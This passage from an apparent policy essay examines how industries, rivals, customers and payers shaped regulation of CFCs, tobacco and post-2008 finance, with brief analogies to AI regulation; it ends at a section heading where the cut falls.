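Falkner focuses more on what happened after the treaty and stresses conflict among businesses. In 1988, most of the industries that used CFCs still defended the 50 per cent cut, so DuPont's announcement divided businesses and made it easier for governments to demand a full phase-out. In Germany, a parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, and in December 1988 the chemical company Hoechst, which got about 0.5 per cent of its turnover from CFCs, declared its support for an eventual phase-out.

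Users also split from producers. Electronics companies had called CFC-113, their cleaning solvent, essential. Within a few years they found other ways to clean circuit boards, or stopped cleaning them, and world consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, and governments saw that a faster phase-out was possible. Conflict among businesses therefore helps to explain why the limits tightened so quickly, but not why DuPont moved first, in 1986. Falkner leaves most of that earlier lobbying to other historians.

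The threat of US rules seems to best explain when DuPont changed its position. The prospect of selling substitutes for CFCs explains why it chose to support a treaty rather than keep fighting regulation.

### How a weak treaty led to a strong one

Kelsey (2014), in *The Green Spiral*, argues that the first, fairly weak treaty led producers to build factories for substitutes. They then had a reason to want a stronger treaty, because those factories would lose money if CFCs stayed on sale. Kelsey, like Jessica Green, calls this a "green spiral", and also finds it in the climate policies of Denmark and California. By the time governments met again in London in June 1990, Benedick understood that DuPont had invested nearly $250 million.

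Kelsey compares what each country's main producer did after Montreal with what its government wanted in London.

| Producer | Investment in substitutes, 1987–1990 | Government's position in London |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, United States | Heavy | Supported a full phase-out by 2000 |
| ICI, Britain | Heavy | Had switched from resisting strict limits to supporting them |
| Atochem, France | Light | Still resisted |
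| Hoechst, Germany | Very little | Supported strict limits anyway |

In three of the four countries, the government's position matched the producer's investments. Germany was the exception, which Kelsey attributes to its unusually strong green movement. Kelsey also quotes a 1990 analysis by Markus Jachtenfuchs, who found that Britain softened its position only after ICI had dropped its total opposition to further cuts. This suggests that ICI influenced the British government, rather than building its factories because it expected the government to change its mind.

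Governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. By 1992 the producers could make more HFC-134a than they could sell, and some openly suggested that a faster phase-out would help. Governments moved the date for most CFCs to 1996 with little argument.

### Where the producers' support ran out

DuPont supported limits on CFCs but resisted limits on the substitutes it planned to sell next. Many early substitutes were HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, though Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, puts the damage at only 2 to 10 per cent of that from CFCs. Environmental groups that had welcomed DuPont's phase-out wanted many HCFCs banned as well. In 1990 a DuPont spokesman warned Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could already replace HCFCs. Congress limited them anyway, but in the 1992 treaty talks the American delegation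 won permission to use them in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030.

HFCs such as HFC-134a contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. A producer that supports regulation will probably favour rules that leave room for its own next product, which is the usual risk of relying on its support. The risk is the same with AI developers that ask for regulation.

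Producers of methyl bromide had no replacement product to sell. Farmers use this gas to sterilise soil before planting, mostly for strawberries and tomatoes. In 1992 governments agreed only to freeze its use from 1995. In the mid-1990s the treaty's scientific advisers calculated that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other remaining measure. Governments did not set an end date for rich countries until 1997, when they chose 2005 and allowed exemptions.

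Those exemptions became very large. A company that wanted to keep using CFCs had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that losing it would cause "significant market disruption". In 1998 the treaty's technical committee reported that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of its uses. According to Gareau, the United States threatened in 2003 to leave the treaty over its exemptions. American strawberry and tomato growers still received almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, which was supposed to be the final year. In 2009 the United States still held more than 90 per cent of the world's exempted total.

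Gareau gives much of the credit for the CFC phase-out to its commercial rewards, and the case of methyl bromide supports this. Methyl bromide's manufacturers had no plans to sell alternatives, so they joined the growers who used it in arguing that none existed. The growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors, especially in China.

The two chemicals also differed in who used them. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread across many companies and was small for most of them. About half of the methyl bromide used in the United States went to Californian strawberries and Florida tomatoes, and Mancur Olson's theory predicts that such a concentrated group of users will organise well. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of producers having no substitute to sell from the effect of users being well organised. Scientific doubt may also have played a part, since the technical committee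 lowered its estimate of methyl bromide's potency by over 40 per cent in 1997.

Halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, show that a ban doesn't always depend on producers having a replacement to sell. Rich countries stopped making halons by 1994, before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Users already held large stocks, and only a small fraction of the halon they released was used on fires, so they could manage by wasting less.

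### Industries that ozone loss would have harmed

Farmers and fishing fleets may have had reason to want limits on CFCs, and DuPont's 1986 statement mentioned damage to crops and marine life. Yet neither Maxwell and Briscoe's history nor Kelsey's chapter on the ozone talks mentions a farm or fishing group that lobbied to protect the ozone layer. The farm lobby in Kelsey's account was fighting to keep methyl bromide. Historians could have overlooked a small campaign, but probably not one strong enough to offset the chemical industry.

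DuPont, and later its competitors, therefore became the main force for restricting CFCs once they expected to earn more from substitutes. Environmental groups supplied the moral argument, as the Baptists do in Bruce Yandle's account. SC Johnson and other spray makers had helped earlier by showing that customers would accept products without CFCs.

It is not very surprising that farmers and fishermen stayed silent. Until 1988 most forecasts put serious ozone loss decades away, and the clearest damage was over Antarctica, where nobody farms. A farmer could not tell how much of a harvest was at risk, and would have shared any benefit from lobbying with every other farmer in the world. The businesses with a measurable loss were American CFC producers, because the 1978 spray-can ban had restricted them but not their European competitors.

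## Those who paid for the damage: tobacco

Farmers could not say how much ozone loss cost them, but the cost of smoking was easier to count because it appeared on hospital bills. A few large organisations paid many of those bills. In the United States, one of the largest was Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, which the states run and partly fund. In 1994 the states began suing cigarette makers to recover their Medicaid spending on smoking-related illness. By the end of 1998 the companies had agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and accept many limits on marketing.

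### Why smokers lost in court

Smokers had been suing for decades without collecting anything. The companies argued that smokers had chosen to smoke and accepted the risk, a defence that the Los Angeles Times' *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat* (1996) described as invincible. The health warnings that Congress required on cigarette packs from 1965 strengthened this defence. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the warnings as an important defence for the companies in court.

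The companies also spent almost without limit on lawyers, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and got the few verdicts against them overturned on appeal. A smoker with lung cancer had a great deal at stake but rarely enough money to fight such a case.

Addiction was the weak point in the companies' defence. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) describes an industry memo warning that nobody could defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, did not publicly admit that nicotine is addictive until 2000.

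### One plaintiff for the whole bill

A Mississippi lawyer, Mike Lewis, suggested suing on behalf of the taxpayers who paid to treat sick smokers, according to Frontline's *States' Medicaid Lawsuits*. He took the idea to the state's attorney general, Mike Moore. On 23 May 1994 Moore announced a suit to recover $940 million that Frontline says the state had spent on treating smokers. He put the current cost at about $100 million a year, and he answered the personal-choice defence by saying that "the state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes".

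The suit also avoided Mancur Olson's problem of large groups. A cost of $100 million a year came to roughly $40 for each resident of Mississippi, far too little to make a taxpayer hire a lawyer, but Moore could sue for the full amount.

States had other advantages over smokers. They could change the law they were suing under, as Florida did in 1994 when it passed an act that barred some of the industry's usual defences, according to EBSCO's *Tobacco industry settlement*. They could also copy each other. About 40 states eventually sued, so companies used to fighting one sick smoker at a time faced dozens of very large claims.

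No jury ruled on the states' legal theory, because every state that went to trial or came close settled before a verdict. The size of the risk may have influenced the decision to settle more than the strength of the argument did. The 1998 agreement, quoted in the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019), gives the expense, delay and uncertainty of further litigation as the reasons for settling.

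In Minnesota, the state and a private payer, the health insurance federation Blue Cross and Blue Shield, sued jointly in August 1994 and settled in 1998, a few months before the national agreement. MNopedia's *State of Minnesota et al. v. Philip Morris et al* credits this suit with ending the companies' run of legal victories. That slightly overstates its role, since Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled, but the suit shows that an insurer could bring such a claim.

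### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett, the weakest of the cigarette companies, was the first to settle. It had less than 2 per cent of the market and was running out of money. According to Frontline, its owner, Bennett LeBow, calculated that if even one state won, Liggett's share of the damages would bankrupt it. In March 1996 his holding company announced a settlement in which five states released Liggett from their Medicaid claims.

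A year later, on 20 March 1997, Liggett made larger concessions in a settlement with 22 states. It admitted that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had aimed some of its marketing at minors. It also promised to hand over internal documents and let its employees testify against the other companies, as The New York Times' *Cigarette Maker Admits That Smoking Can Cause Cancer* (1997) reported.

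The attorneys general wanted Liggett's witnesses and documents, and the states gave up very little money to get them. Liggett would pay the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* put the previous year's profits at about $8 million, which would have meant $2 million a year for 22 states to share. But Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997) reported that the attorneys general expected no money, because Liggett had not been profitable.

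The plaintiffs divided the defendants, which reverses the roles in Che and Spier's model. Liggett survived by handing over evidence that made every other company more likely to lose. This was a private way out, since Liggett did not campaign for a law, but it was unusual because it helped the people who wanted limits.

Three months later, on 20 June 1997, the big companies accepted a deal worth $368 billion. Liggett's evidence was probably one reason, but they had others. Dozens of states were suing them, the Justice Department was investigating whether their executives had lied to Congress, and in 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. We cannot tell from the dates how much each reason mattered.

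### What the states won

The 1997 deal would have given the FDA limited authority over tobacco, but it needed congressional approval. The Senate considered a stricter bill instead and failed to pass it. The states and the companies then negotiated a contract that did not need a vote in Congress. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, and Liggett's parent company also joined. The other four states had already settled separately.

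The companies agreed to pay over $206 billion in the first 25 years and to go on paying after that. A summary by the Pennsylvania Attorney General lists what they gave up in marketing:

- cartoon characters
- billboards and advertisements on public transport
- clothes and other merchandise with cigarette brand names
- payments for showing cigarettes in films, television programmes and video games
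- sponsorship of team sports

The agreement also weakened the industry's lobbying. The companies closed the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for them, and two research bodies. They promised not to oppose new state or local laws meant to reduce youth smoking. They also had to publish their internal documents online, which is why researchers know so much about what they did next.

A payer that only wanted its money back would have had little reason to ask for any of this. The attorneys general were recovering money, but they also answered to voters who wanted fewer teenagers to smoke.

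American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The settlement was not the only cause, since states also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in more places over those years. One direct effect of the settlement was higher cigarette prices. Richard Daynard of the Tobacco Products Liability Project told the American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement* that the payments forced the companies to raise them. Through those higher prices, smokers supplied much of the money that the companies owed for making them ill.

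The payments also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales, because they continue only while the settling companies sell cigarettes in the United States and are worth less when people quit. McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, observe that most states did not spend the money on tobacco control and came to rely on it in their budgets. The political scientist Martha Derthick went further in a 2004 book, *Up in Smoke*, arguing that the states had been more interested in revenue than in reducing smoking. The marketing limits are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but the states' later spending supports much of it.

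### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

The settlement left the FDA without authority over tobacco. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers had sued to block the agency's 1996 claim to that authority, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in March 2000. Shortly afterwards, Philip Morris began saying publicly that it wanted regulation.

To find out why, McDaniel and Malone searched the company's internal documents from October 1998 to December 2004. They found more than 18,000 and arranged the roughly 3,000 relevant ones into a chronological case study. They concluded that Philip Morris mainly wanted to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. In a company poll from March 2001, 50 per cent of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but this fell to 35 per cent once they knew that the company supported FDA regulation.

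Executives also told the board that some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. In public, the company said it wanted predictable rules. It had tested possible explanations on twelve focus groups, which found business motives more believable than moral ones.

Competitors suspected that Philip Morris backed the bill to protect its market lead. It had about 51 per cent of the American market and R. J. Reynolds about 28 per cent, according to Investor's Business Daily. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for rivals to take customers from the market leader. Oneindia (2007) reported that some in the industry called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman called it "the most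 anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades".

These explanations are compatible, and the documents are not enough to determine how much weight each deserves. Most of the documents date from 2000 and 2001, so they reveal little about why Philip Morris later accepted a tougher bill than it had first wanted. They show that the company found its rivals' hostility useful. One of its lawyers told a congressman that opposition from the other companies would stop the bill from looking "pro-tobacco".

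Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, by 307 votes to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate. The Act gave Philip Morris some of what it had asked for eight years earlier.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power for the FDA to remove it entirely | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
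| Warnings | Text only, covering 25 per cent of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on front and back |
| Advertising | No new limits on marketing seen mainly by adults | Let the FDA restrict advertising and promotion |
| State law | Keep the preemption clause of the 1965 labelling law | Let states regulate marketing, but preempted state standards for the product itself |

The Act also prohibited the FDA from banning cigarettes outright. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need the agency's approval, which suited a company whose main brand was the most popular. Congress banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but left menthol for the FDA to consider later.

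Several large health charities supported the bill alongside Philip Morris, the kind of alliance Bruce Yandle called bootleggers and Baptists. Glantz and colleagues think the charities conceded too much. The basic terms dated from years when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and the bill's supporters did not renegotiate them after the 2008 election. Glantz and colleagues also object to the industry's non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee, because a federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had corrupted an earlier government panel on smoking.

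Philip Morris's support probably made the bill easier to pass, but it was hardly the trigger. The company announced its support nine years before the Act passed. The Senate had passed a similar bill in 2004 and the House another in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). The difference in 2009 was an administration that strongly supported the bill, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

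Reynolds continued to fight the Act after it passed, and within three months it sued with Lorillard and other manufacturers to overturn parts of the Act on advertising, marketing and labelling. *RJR, Other Tobacco Companies Go To Court to Evade Regulation by FDA* (Myers, 2009) reported the suit for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the charities that had backed the bill.

### Businesses on the industry's side

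Most restaurants and bars made little or nothing from cigarettes, but cigarette makers needed their help to fight smoking bans because politicians would listen more readily to a restaurant owner than to a tobacco company. In 1993 a Philip Morris analyst estimated that bans would lead smokers to smoke three to five fewer cigarettes a day, cutting manufacturers' profits by more than $1 billion a year.

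Internal documents show how the companies recruited these allies. In 1987 Beverly Hills banned smoking in restaurants. A public relations firm working for the industry created the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, which claimed that business had fallen by 30 per cent, and the council weakened the ban. Sales tax records later showed no loss. The industry went on to fund and work with more than 65 hospitality groups around the United States, and many owners came to believe that a ban would ruin them.

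The California Restaurant Association supported a state law against smoking in all restaurants and bars. It did so largely because restaurants expected to pay for the damage if workers who had breathed customers' smoke sued them.

Philip Morris looked for allies well beyond restaurants. When Massachusetts proposed making the company disclose its ingredients, it used polling to learn which other industries would be the most useful allies, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*, a study of the company's documents. It then presented the rule as a threat to those industries too.

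Companies that sold nicotine gum and patches had reason to oppose the tobacco industry, because they gained whenever a smoker tried to quit. Bhavna Shamasunder and Lisa Bero studied 187 internal tobacco industry documents, mostly from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, and found that financial ties to tobacco firms were one reason these companies were so quiet. UCSF's *Tobacco firms used financial ties to weaken market for anti-smoking products* (2002) summarises the results. A subsidiary of Dow Chemical made Nicorette gum, while Dow sold Philip Morris about $8 million of chemicals in 1982. The subsidiary published a newsletter that gave doctors figures on deaths from smoking. Philip Morris complained, and Dow stopped the newsletter after one issue.

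In 1984 Philip Morris suspended all purchases from Dow. According to CBS News' *More Dirty Linen For Big Tobacco*, a company memo argued that no customer would spend millions with a supplier that used the profits to attack the customer's product. Philip Morris resumed buying after Dow changed its marketing.

Something similar happened in the early 1990s at Ciba-Geigy, which made both the Habitrol nicotine patch and farm chemicals for tobacco growers. Philip Morris complained to the farm chemicals division about the patch's "Smokebusters" campaign, and staff there passed the complaint to their colleagues in pharmaceuticals. Ciba-Geigy dropped the slogan and agreed to avoid an anti-smoking theme.

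The documents concern advertising, so they do not prove that either company would otherwise have lobbied against cigarettes. Dow also noted that Nicorette sold well despite the alleged pressure. But if a customer could get a newsletter about smoking deaths cancelled, publicly campaigning for higher cigarette taxes would have been much riskier for either company. Matthew Paterson's argument implies that makers of substitutes are a strong counterweight, but that may be true only when they do not depend on the beneficiary industry for sales.

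### Why insurers left it to the states

Life and health insurers paid for a good deal of smoking-related illness and death, yet few did what Blue Cross did in Minnesota. Some critics blamed their investments. In 2009 J. Wesley Boyd and two colleagues at Harvard Medical School used a commercial database of company ownership to count at least $4.4 billion of tobacco holdings among American, Canadian and British insurers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Health, life insurers hold billions in tobacco stocks* (2009). One of the colleagues, David Himmelstein, said in Scientific American's *Health insurers want you to keep smoking, Harvard doctors say* that an owner of so much tobacco stock is less likely to join an anti-tobacco coalition.

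Several insurers disputed the figures. Boyd's team put the Canadian insurer Sun Life's tobacco holdings at just over $1 billion, but Sun Life told Kingsbury, for *How Much Do Life Insurers Profit from Tobacco?* (2009), that tobacco made up less than 0.005 per cent of its $100 billion portfolio, or under $5 million. Shares that insurers held for clients, for example in index funds, may explain part of the gap. Health insurers, who paid smokers' medical bills most directly, had largely sold their tobacco holdings since the 1990s.

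Even on Boyd's figures, tobacco was only about 1 per cent of Sun Life's investments, which seems too little to explain decades of inaction. His team's observation that insurers charged smokers higher premiums, or refused to cover them, explains more, because it means smoking did not have to cost insurers anything. Insurers that face claims over AI could also raise premiums or refuse cover.

States could not avoid the costs of smoking as private insurers could. They could not turn poor patients away from Medicaid for smoking, or charge smokers enough to cover their treatment, so their costs kept rising until they sued. They also had powers that no insurer has, such as changing the law on liability. The payers that effectively opposed the tobacco industry were therefore mostly governments, and the one insurer prominent in the early suits was a co-plaintiff with a state.

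## Customers and rivals of the banks: finance

A company that buys from a dangerous industry wants its product, unlike the states that sued cigarette makers. After the 2008 financial crisis, two groups of American banks' business customers lobbied over the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Retailers fought the banks over debit card fees. Industrial companies that used derivatives sided with the banks on many points and asked to be exempt from the new rules. Both groups got much of what they wanted.

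### Retailers and the debit card fee

When a shopper pays by debit card, the shop pays a fee to the bank that issued the card. Visa and Mastercard set these fees, and few shops could afford to refuse their cards. In 2009 the fees averaged 44 cents a purchase and totaled about $16 billion.

Retailers had been asking Congress for help for several years, and they were well placed to organise. Supermarkets, convenience stores, petrol stations and restaurants already had trade associations, which campaigned together as the Merchants Payments Coalition. The biggest chains paid so much in fees that lobbying was worthwhile for them even if they acted alone, as Mancur Olson's theory would predict. Small shops provided supporters in every congressional district. In 2009, 7-Eleven collected more than a million signatures from its customers.

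The crisis gave them a bill to amend that was likely to pass. In May 2010 Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois proposed an amendment requiring the Federal Reserve to keep debit fees "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of a transaction. He exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which made it harder for the big banks to present the measure as an attack on local ones. The Senate adopted the Durbin amendment by 64 votes to 33.

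In December 2010 the Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents. The banks asked Congress to delay it, and on 8 June 2011 the Senate voted 54 to 45 in their favour, but the delay failed because it needed 60 votes. Since the retailers already had their law, they needed only enough votes to block a new one.

The banks did better with the Federal Reserve. Later that month it capped the fee at 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase, the formula at issue in a later ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2024). Banks that met fraud-prevention standards could add another cent. With that cent, the cap on a $40 purchase was 24 cents, so retailers saved 20 cents on the average fee instead of the 32 cents they would have saved under the original proposal. Some sellers of cheap items ended up paying more, because the card networks had charged them less than the cap and now raised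 their fees to it.

Retailers have been fighting in court for the rest. In 2021 two North Dakota trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, and a truck stop called Corner Post joined them. The lower courts ruled that the six-year deadline for challenging the rule had passed. But Corner Post had opened only in 2018, and in 2024 the Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), that the six years begin when a rule first harms the plaintiff. The remaining dispute was over how to read one sentence of the amendment. The U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota (2025) remarked that more precise grammar might have avoided over a decade of litigation, and ruled for Corner Post.

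On 26 October 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the ruling for the truck stop. KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026) reports that the judges objected to letting banks use the fee to recover labour, technology and fraud-prevention costs, because Congress had meant it to cover only transaction processing. The Federal Reserve must rewrite the rule, but the order is on hold while it has a chance to appeal, so the 2011 cap still applies for now. A federal judge in Kentucky reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported that another appeals court was due to hear a challenge in October.

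The two sides disagree about what a lower cap would do. America's Credit Unions' *Fed interchange rule challenge heard by appeals court* argues that the North Dakota ruling would push fees far below what card issuers spend. Senator Dick Durbin filed a brief supporting the retailers, and his office's statement, *Durbin Files Amicus Brief In Support Of The U.S. District Court* (2026), describes the existing cap as higher than the amendment intended.

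The retailers' coalition has held together unusually well. The Retail Litigation Center (2026) filed a brief supporting Corner Post with associations of food sellers, convenience stores, restaurants and small businesses, and with retail federations from several states. A private settlement has not ended the campaign. In June 2026 a judge approved one between merchants, Visa and Mastercard in a fee dispute about two decades old, and retail lobbyists were objecting within hours (Adams, 2026, *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*). In November nine trade associations sued over federal rules that could block an Illinois law limiting card fees on sales taxes and tips (Dabo, 2026, *US retailers sue banking regulators over credit card processing fee rules*).

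None of this made another financial crisis less likely. The crisis created an opening for a rule that retailers had wanted for other reasons.

### Companies that used derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. An airline might use one to fix the price of next year's fuel, and an exporter to fix an exchange rate. Many of these contracts are private deals with one of a few large banks, known as dealers. *Governing the World's Biggest Market* (Helleiner, Pagliari and Spagna, 2018) puts the notional value of privately traded derivatives at $684 trillion at the end of 2008. Notional value is the sum the contracts refer to, which was far more than anyone stood to lose on them. Even so, losses on derivatives had brought down the insurer AIG, which the government had to rescue.

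Governments responded by pushing more of these trades onto exchanges and through clearinghouses. A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a contract and covers the loss if one of them fails to pay, and it requires collateral from both in return. Industrial companies had often hedged without posting collateral, and they now faced having to set cash aside for it.

*Leveraged Interests* (Pagliari and Young, 2014) reports that the number of non-financial companies and associations lobbying Congress about derivatives rose more than tenfold between the years just before the crisis and 2009. The US Chamber of Commerce organised many of them into the Coalition for Derivatives End-Users, whose members included Ford, Boeing, IBM and Apple. The coalition wrote to all members of Congress, asking them to exempt companies that used derivatives to reduce ordinary business risks. Americans for Financial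 Reform, an alliance of consumer, labour and small business groups, replied that such exemptions might create loopholes "large enough to fly a jet aircraft through".

The dealers had little credibility after the bailouts, so they began to cite their customers' interests. Barney Frank, who steered the bill through the House of Representatives, accused them of using the customers as hostages. He also said that he had not cared whether dealers disliked the rules, but had started to listen when the objections came from companies that needed derivatives to produce goods.

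Congress exempted those companies from the clearing and exchange-trading requirements. The dealers didn't get the same exemption for trades among themselves, but they benefited from the coalition's opposition to several measures aimed only at banks, including limits on customised contracts. The coalition had opposed these measures because it expected banks to pass on the cost. Pagliari and Young think this joint opposition helped to weaken or defeat proposals that would have shrunk the market for credit derivatives, the type at the centre of the crisis.

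An earlier German dispute is better evidence that customers can change an outcome. In 1999 an international committee of bank regulators drafted new rules on how much capital banks must hold against loans. German banks warned that this would hurt lending to small companies, and their regulators rejected the argument. Then associations of manufacturers and craftsmen took the same complaint to members of parliament. The chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, threatened to block the agreement in Europe, and in July 2002 the committee eased the requirements for loans to small firms. The banks' demand had stayed much the same, which suggests that their customers' support mattered, though an approaching election also made politicians more attentive.

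### Exemptions after the law had passed

Dodd-Frank left regulators to decide many details, so the lobbying continued. In *The Second Half*, Pagliari (2018) collected 2,781 comment letters and records of 1,331 meetings from 2010 to 2014. More than half of the organisations that took part came from outside finance, but financial firms held about three-quarters of the meetings. Dealers or groups close to them made up 12 of the 20 most frequent lobbyists.

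One fight was over which firms counted as dealers and had to follow the strictest rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main derivatives regulator, proposed to include any firm that dealt in more than $100 million of swaps, a common kind of derivative, in a year. Energy companies objected that hedging a single large cargo of crude oil could exceed that amount. BP, Shell and Constellation Energy suggested a threshold of $3.5 billion. A House committee approved a bill to exempt users of derivatives, and in 2012 the CFTC raised the threshold to as much as $8 billion, more than twice what those companies had asked for. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, had expected more than 200 firms to register as dealers. By March 2017 only 104 had registered, three of them energy or commodity companies.

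The large dealer banks opposed this change because it let potential competitors escape rules that the banks had to follow. The industrial companies were therefore pursuing their own interests, not simply repeating what the banks had told them.

The two groups agreed on other rules. The CFTC wanted a buyer on the new trading platforms to request prices from at least five participants, which would have made it harder for a bank to overcharge. Banks, fund managers, most trading platforms and the industrial users all objected. The CFTC cut the minimum to two, rising to three after an initial period. The users gave up some protection against high prices, apparently because they feared that showing their orders to more traders would move the market against them.

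### Whom other businesses support

Pagliari and Young wanted to know whether cases like these were typical. They gathered 20,235 responses to 562 public consultations held between 1996 and 2012, covering finance and four other sectors. Businesses wrote 89 per cent of the responses about finance, and consumer groups wrote about 1 per cent. Many of these businesses were not facing the regulation themselves. Companies from outside finance sent 24 per cent of the business responses on financial rules. In the other sectors, the share from outside companies was 20 per cent for energy, 11 per cent for both agriculture and health, and 5 per cent for telecoms.

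That count doesn't show which side the outsiders took. In a second study, *Capital United?*, Pagliari and Young (2015) drew on 19,597 letters from 630 consultations. For each of 193 randomly sampled consultations, they read up to four letters from the regulated industry and up to four from businesses in other sectors, and recorded whether each writer wanted the rule stricter, looser or unchanged. They then scored each consultation by how many outsiders wrote and how closely those outsiders agreed with the regulated industry.

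Finance received more support from other businesses than the remaining sectors did as a group. Energy came close, and the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because nearly every company needs credit and power, although nearly every company also needs telecoms, and that industry received much less support.

Pagliari and Young tested whether a sector's economic size or companies' dependence on bank loans explained how much support the sector received. Sectors that produced a larger share of national output tended to get more support, but a larger share of employment made no clear difference. Dependence on bank loans did not explain the pattern. Bank credit supplied 13 per cent of companies' outside funding in the United States in 2011 and 50 per cent in Germany, yet banks were not clearly better supported in the European Union's consultations than in American ones.

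A third study, *The Interest Ecology of Financial Regulation* (Pagliari and Young, 2016), examines who opposes the financial industry. Charities and campaign groups usually disagree with it but seldom take part. Other businesses mostly agree with it, but they take part so often that the minority who disagree are the most common source of opposition. That opposition is weak, and the groups involved vary by issue.

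Letters are good evidence of which side businesses took, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone listened to them. They take little effort to write, and they leave out private conversations and companies that were content to say nothing.

### Farmers, airlines and commodity speculation

Some companies that used derivatives wanted stricter rules, at least for other traders. Food and oil prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, and many farm groups, fuel distributors and airlines blamed investment funds, which had been buying large amounts of commodity derivatives. In July 2008 the heads of twelve American airlines wrote to their customers, asking them to press Congress to curb oil speculation.

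The banks' customers wanted position limits, which cap the number of contracts one trader can hold in a commodity. Clapp and Helleiner (2012), in *Troubled Futures?*, attribute the American push for tighter rules partly to domestic groups worried about the surge of investment in commodities. Those groups gained influence through alliances, including one with consumer, religious and campaign organisations. Dodd-Frank required the limits, and Pagliari and Young treat this as a case of customers defeating the banks.

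The victory took ten years to produce a lasting rule. The CFTC approved limits in October 2011 by a 3–2 vote, nine months after the legal deadline, according to Better Markets' *Divided CFTC OKs commodity trading caps*. Two dealer associations sued, and in autumn 2012 a federal court threw out the rule because the CFTC had not shown it was necessary. In November 2013 the CFTC abandoned its appeal and proposed a new version nearly 400 pages long. By then the subject had drawn more than 23,000 comments, the most for any of the agency's proposals, according to IATP, a research group on farm and trade policy.

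Commodity prices later fell, and much of the pressure for position limits fell with them. Chris Giancarlo, a Republican member of the CFTC, told Energy Risk in *Position limits are an idea whose time has passed* that limits now seemed out of date. The agency finally adopted them on 15 October 2020. Even then, Zwirb, a lawyer who had advised two former CFTC chairmen, complained in *Limits on Energy Derivatives* that the agency had not properly explained their purpose.

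The customers were also divided. Non-financial companies accounted for 68 per cent of the lobbying on position limits that Pagliari recorded, but many of them opposed the limits. According to Energy Risk's *Revived Dodd-Frank position limits worry energy firms*, position limits angered the energy industry more than any other CFTC rule under Dodd-Frank. A company that only buys fuel is better off if speculation falls and prices settle, but an oil company may also trade fuel contracts on a large scale, and a limit might restrict that trading.

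### Why the customers took different sides

Retailers and manufacturers lobbied over the same bill in the same year, when banks were deeply unpopular. Both had strong trade associations, which may explain why both did well but cannot explain why they wanted opposite things.

The card fee transferred money from shops to banks. If the cap fell by ten cents, a shop saved ten cents on each purchase and lost nothing it valued. The banks could try to recover the money from their depositors, but the shop would not bear that cost.

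Derivatives rules gave each company a small share of the benefits of a safer financial system, but at a definite cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing would force a manufacturer to set aside $50 million, which it borrows at 6 per cent a year. The rule then costs it $3 million a year. If another crisis would cost the company $400 million, and the rules as a whole reduce the yearly chance of one by one percentage point, they save it an expected $4 million a year, so it should prefer the rules to no rules. But its own contracts barely affect the risk of a crisis. If it can get an exemption while everyone else complies, it keeps nearly all of the $4 million benefit and saves the $3 million. Each company has the same reason to seek an exemption, and the safety benefit shrinks as more of them get one.

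Position limits fall between these cases. Airlines and farmers expected lower or steadier prices, and the limits cost them little because Congress exempted genuine hedging. But the benefit was less certain than a saving on card fees, because economists disagreed about whether speculators had raised prices.

Customers are therefore most likely to oppose a beneficiary industry over its prices, and may defend it when a safety rule would raise them. Companies that use AI, which now have their own council, could have reasons both to oppose AI developers and to defend them.

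### Rivals within finance

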